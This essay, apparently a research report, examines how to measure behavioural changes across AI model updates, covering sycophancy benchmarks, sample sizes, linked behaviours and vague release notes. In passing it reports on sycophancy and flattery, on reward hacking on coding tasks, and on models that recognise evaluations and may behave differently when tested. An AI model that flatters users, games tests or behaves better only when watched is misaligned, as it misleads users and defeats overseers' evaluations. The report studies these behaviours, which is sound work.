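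Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving any evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave way 33 points less often, but it also became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given a note containing the evidence. Training for both goals at once solved the problem in this case, but it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets.

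An update announced as "less sycophantic" could have improved the model's judgement or just made it more stubborn. A benchmark can distinguish the two by reporting both how often the model abandons a right answer under pressure alone and how often it corrects a wrong answer when shown good evidence.

Even a sound measure of sycophancy is a poor guide to harm. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the participant was already leaning towards. Yet chatting with it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also gave them useful information. The researchers had surveyed 249 experts, and 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would push these decisions further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence, so sycophancy still mattered, but the text of the conversations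 was misleading about the chatbot's effect on decisions.

Small choices of wording also add uncertainty. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, reported that models give in more often when a user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that SycEval's milder early objections named an alternative answer, while the equivalent late ones didn't. Naming an answer made models adopt it 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both early and late objections named an answer, the timing result reversed in three of the five set-ups tested.

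The audit also compared two instructions to reply with only a letter, one placed in the question and the other in the objection. With the instruction in the question, one small model gave way to the objection 19 points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. Even if the old and new versions are tested with the same template, an update that changes how the model responds to a formatting instruction may change its sycophancy score for that reason alone. A benchmark with several templates can at least show whether a result depends on one of them.

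### The price of detail

Suppose a behaviour appears in 5 per cent of the old version's answers and 6 per cent of the new version's. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent level, a lab needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,200

independent answers from each version. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt can reduce the number, perhaps by half if they usually behave alike.

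A detailed benchmark might test 200 behaviours in each of 20 contexts, such as homework, medical questions and relationship advice, for a total of 4,000 tests. If each test needs 8,200 answers from each version, comparing two versions takes almost 66 million answers. At one cent to generate and grade each answer, this would cost the lab about $656,000 for every update.

Some tests can use the same answers, because a program can check one answer for emoji, lists and length. If all 200 behaviours could be tested on the same answers, the lab would need only 164,000 answers per version, though it would still have to make 33 million judgements. But many behaviours need their own prompts, because a question about train times, for example, won't show whether the model praises bad business plans.

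If the update changed nothing, 4,000 tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 200 false alarms. Controlling the false discovery rate would remove most of them, but a stricter threshold needs more data. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the whole benchmark at 5 per cent, the lab would need about 28,000 answers per version for each test instead of 8,200.

Existing benchmarks are much smaller. SycoDrift, a test set by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, divides sycophancy alone into 210 combinations of subject, persuasion tactic, stakes and the user's openness to disagreement. Its 3,298 prompts come to about 16 per combination. If each version answers each prompt once and the behaviour occurs about half the time, 16 prompts can detect only changes of about 50 percentage points or more. The categories also overlap. In a sample of 210 prompts, two LLM judges agreed that the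 intended tactic was dominant in only 23 per cent.

Good prompts also take a lot of work to write. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks that are easy for people but that at least one AI model has got wrong. The team at Google wrote 1,575 prompts in groups of five variants, had four people attempt one prompt from each group, checked the rest for ambiguity and wrong reference answers, and kept 544. These questions had definite answers, and prompts about tact would probably need at least as much checking.

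A lab can avoid much of the work by measuring a few broad behaviours precisely and testing the finer categories only when a broad score changes. However, this method misses changes that affect one small context, or that go in opposite directions in two contexts and cancel out.

### One change can move several behaviours

Training a model to change one behaviour can change others, so a developer can't adjust the behaviours on a list of 200 one at a time. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, including OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, on the rewritten replies.

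The warm models made more factual mistakes. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the training data contains, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The likely cause was therefore warmth itself, or something that came with it in the rewritten replies.

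Standard tests showed little of the damage. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A lab that measured only warmth, general ability and refusals would have concluded that the update made its model friendlier without making it worse in other ways.

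A friendlier update doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Commercial developers use more elaborate training than Ibrahim and colleagues did, and it may reward warmth and accuracy together. When they asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may also be rare in practice.

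Linked behaviours make an update difficult to describe. If one change in training alters warmth, length, accuracy and agreement together, a report that lists four separate findings can make it look like four changes. A note that mentions only the warmth omits changes that could hurt somebody, such as lower accuracy. The best remedy is to test the behaviours that earlier research has linked to the intended change, and to train a comparison model in the opposite style, as the *Nature* study did. The comparison model needs an extra training run, which a lab may not want to pay for when the update is minor.

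### Test prompts and real conversations

Most benchmarks send a model a single message with no prior context. In ChatGPT, the model may also receive a long conversation and stored information about the user, and it can behave differently there than in the API. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) warned that tests without such context may underestimate sycophancy, and noted that companies reveal little about how they build and use memory profiles.

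Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also increased it, even one with a different person. A long analytical text slightly reduced it, so context length was not the cause. An update that changed how a model uses memory, as part of OpenAI's April 2025 update did, could therefore make the model more sycophantic for regular users without changing its score on a benchmark of isolated prompts. Running part of the benchmark with invented user profiles would help, but would require more answers.

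Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each. The models gave a test transcript a higher score for being a test than a real one 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. The scores depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts, because all the models rated those from one Claude model as the most natural.

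A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice and behave as usual. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Kaplan found that behaviour changed as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

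One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tests may be impossible to disguise because they involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to a model.

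Test recognition matters most in a comparison of two versions when one version is better at it. Suppose both versions flatter real users equally often, but only the new one recognises the tests and flatters less during them. The benchmark will then show an improvement that users don't experience. A lab can look for this by counting how often each version mentions being tested, both in the benchmark and in real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives such counts for a model called Beam, which mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in one test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report cautions that a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

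### Scores near the top of the scale

If a model behaves well on 98 per cent of a benchmark's prompts, an update can raise its score by at most 2 points, and a small decline is hard to distinguish from noise. GPT-5.5 Instant's scores for emotional reliance, for example, were already close to 99 per cent in May 2026, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about the June update.

*Humanity's First Exam* deals with this by requiring consistency. Its 544 prompts form 136 groups, each with four versions of the same simple task, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every prompt from each of 18 models. If c of the six are right, the probability that four answers picked at random are all right is

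c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

If a model gets five out of six answers right, its ordinary score is 83 per cent, but this probability is only 33 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities for the four prompts in a group gives the chance that the model gets all 16 answers right. The table shows the average percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
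|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 100 | 86.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 100 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time. The stricter score also widens the gap between the two successive versions of GPT Sol from 1.2 to 7.8 points. But it is noisier, so if we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, the gap grows only from about 1.0 to 1.9 standard errors, which is still inconclusive.

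Repeated answers can also help show whether a model fails consistently or unpredictably. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The leading models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. An update that fixed only the unpredictable failures would make the product more dependable without giving it any new ability.

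Counting only the groups a model gets entirely right could help measure the effect of the changes to thinking time that OpenAI makes under the same model name. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, it still solved almost every group at least once, but the share of groups it got entirely right fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent. OpenAI used a similar rule when it launched o3-pro in June 2025, counting a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts.

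Measuring consistency works for behaviours with a clear pass or fail, such as giving safe advice to somebody in distress. It doesn't work for humour, since a model can tell the same joke every time without becoming funnier. For behaviours that vary by degree, a lab can use a graded scale or harder prompts.

### When a benchmark becomes a training target

Developers are tempted to train on a good benchmark, but doing so makes it less informative. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it used thumbs ratings both to train and to test GPT-4o. In the fact-checking experiment by Ma and colleagues, training made the model yield to pressure less often but also made it less able to accept corrections. A benchmark that measured only yielding would have shown only the improvement.

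Training can distort a benchmark's results even if the training data doesn't contain the test questions. Kaplan describes research by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that merely learning about evaluations during training may make models behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested.

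Benchmark builders usually keep prompts secret to stop models from memorising the answers. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private. But secrecy doesn't prevent a model from being trained on many similar prompts. Outsiders also can't check the private prompts for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever runs the test.

When a lab regularly replaces a benchmark's prompts, it can't compare scores from before and after a replacement unless it runs the same model versions on both sets. It can also keep the staff who choose training data from seeing the benchmark, and compare the benchmark results with a sample of real conversations. If flattery falls by half in the benchmark but stays level in real use, the lab has probably trained the model to do well on the benchmark.

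### Telling users what changed

A lab that has measured a change still has to describe it. OpenAI's release notes vary widely in how much a reader could verify.

| Date | Model | What the note tells users | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | Users tend to prefer it | Nothing about the answers |
| 5 Nov 2024 | GPT-4o mini | OpenAI has updated it | Nothing |
| 29 Jan 2025 | GPT-4o | More emoji, among other changes | Share of answers with emoji |
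| 27 Mar 2025 | GPT-4o | Fewer emoji and layered headings, slightly more concise | Emoji, headings and length |
| 16 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" | Frequency of the quoted phrases |

In January 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", and two months later it reported fewer emoji. Emoji are easy to count, but neither note gives a figure. "A bit more" could mean that the share of answers with emoji rose from 5 to 6 per cent or from 20 to 40, and readers can't tell whether the March update fully reversed the January increase. OpenAI listed the March changes under "'Fuzzy' improvements" and cited early testers' impressions as its source, so it may not have counted the emoji.

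Countable features also draw attention away from more important ones. A release note about emoji is easy to write and check, but OpenAI had to withdraw an update in April 2025 because of the model's flattery, which is harder to count. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information and that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle. This suggests that release notes are sometimes vague because a lab has misjudged its own update, and not only because it lacks ways to describe the changes.

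OpenAI gave a different explanation in its note of 3 March 2026 on GPT-5.3 Instant, saying that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks. That is true of some aspects of tone. But 13 days later OpenAI updated the same model to reduce teaser phrases, which a simple text search can find. OpenAI didn't say whether the earlier update had introduced them, but a benchmark that counted such phrases would have detected them either way. Some problems of tone may therefore be missing from benchmarks only because nobody has included them.

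### The case for a small fixed battery

These obstacles apply mainly to a benchmark that tries to cover everything. A critic could argue that users don't need 4,000 results, and that a small set of tests would be far more useful than most release notes if the company reran it at every update and published the results.

Suppose a battery covers 20 behaviours with 500 prompts each. At a cent per answer, testing both versions costs $200. For a behaviour that occurs in 20 per cent of answers, a test at the 5 per cent significance level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, or a smaller change if the lab pairs the two versions' answers to each prompt. Across the 20 behaviours, that level would produce about one false alarm per update. Testing at the 1 per cent level would reduce this to about one every five updates, but the detectable change would rise to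 8 or 9 points.

Small tests have already answered useful questions. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 fixed messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. Kaplan's 95 questions were enough to detect shifts of a few points in favourable conditions. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued after the April 2025 failure that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", and asked what such tests would have shown (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*).

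A battery of tests measures only what its designers include, so twenty reassuring results could lead readers to think that nothing else had changed. The battery would also be an obvious training target, and its scores would rise towards the maximum. These limitations are good reasons to publish error bars and, whenever users report a new problem, to add a test for it and run that test on the old version too. They don't justify leaving out the figures, because readers told only that "users tend to prefer it" have even less protection against changes that nobody measured.

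The remaining objection is commercial, because a company that publishes the same 20 scores every month will sometimes have to publish a worse one, and journalists and competitors will notice. OpenAI has already done this for some behaviours, publishing lower scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in its August 2026 safety report. Adding scores for flattery, hedging and willingness to accept corrections would take a few thousand more model answers per update.
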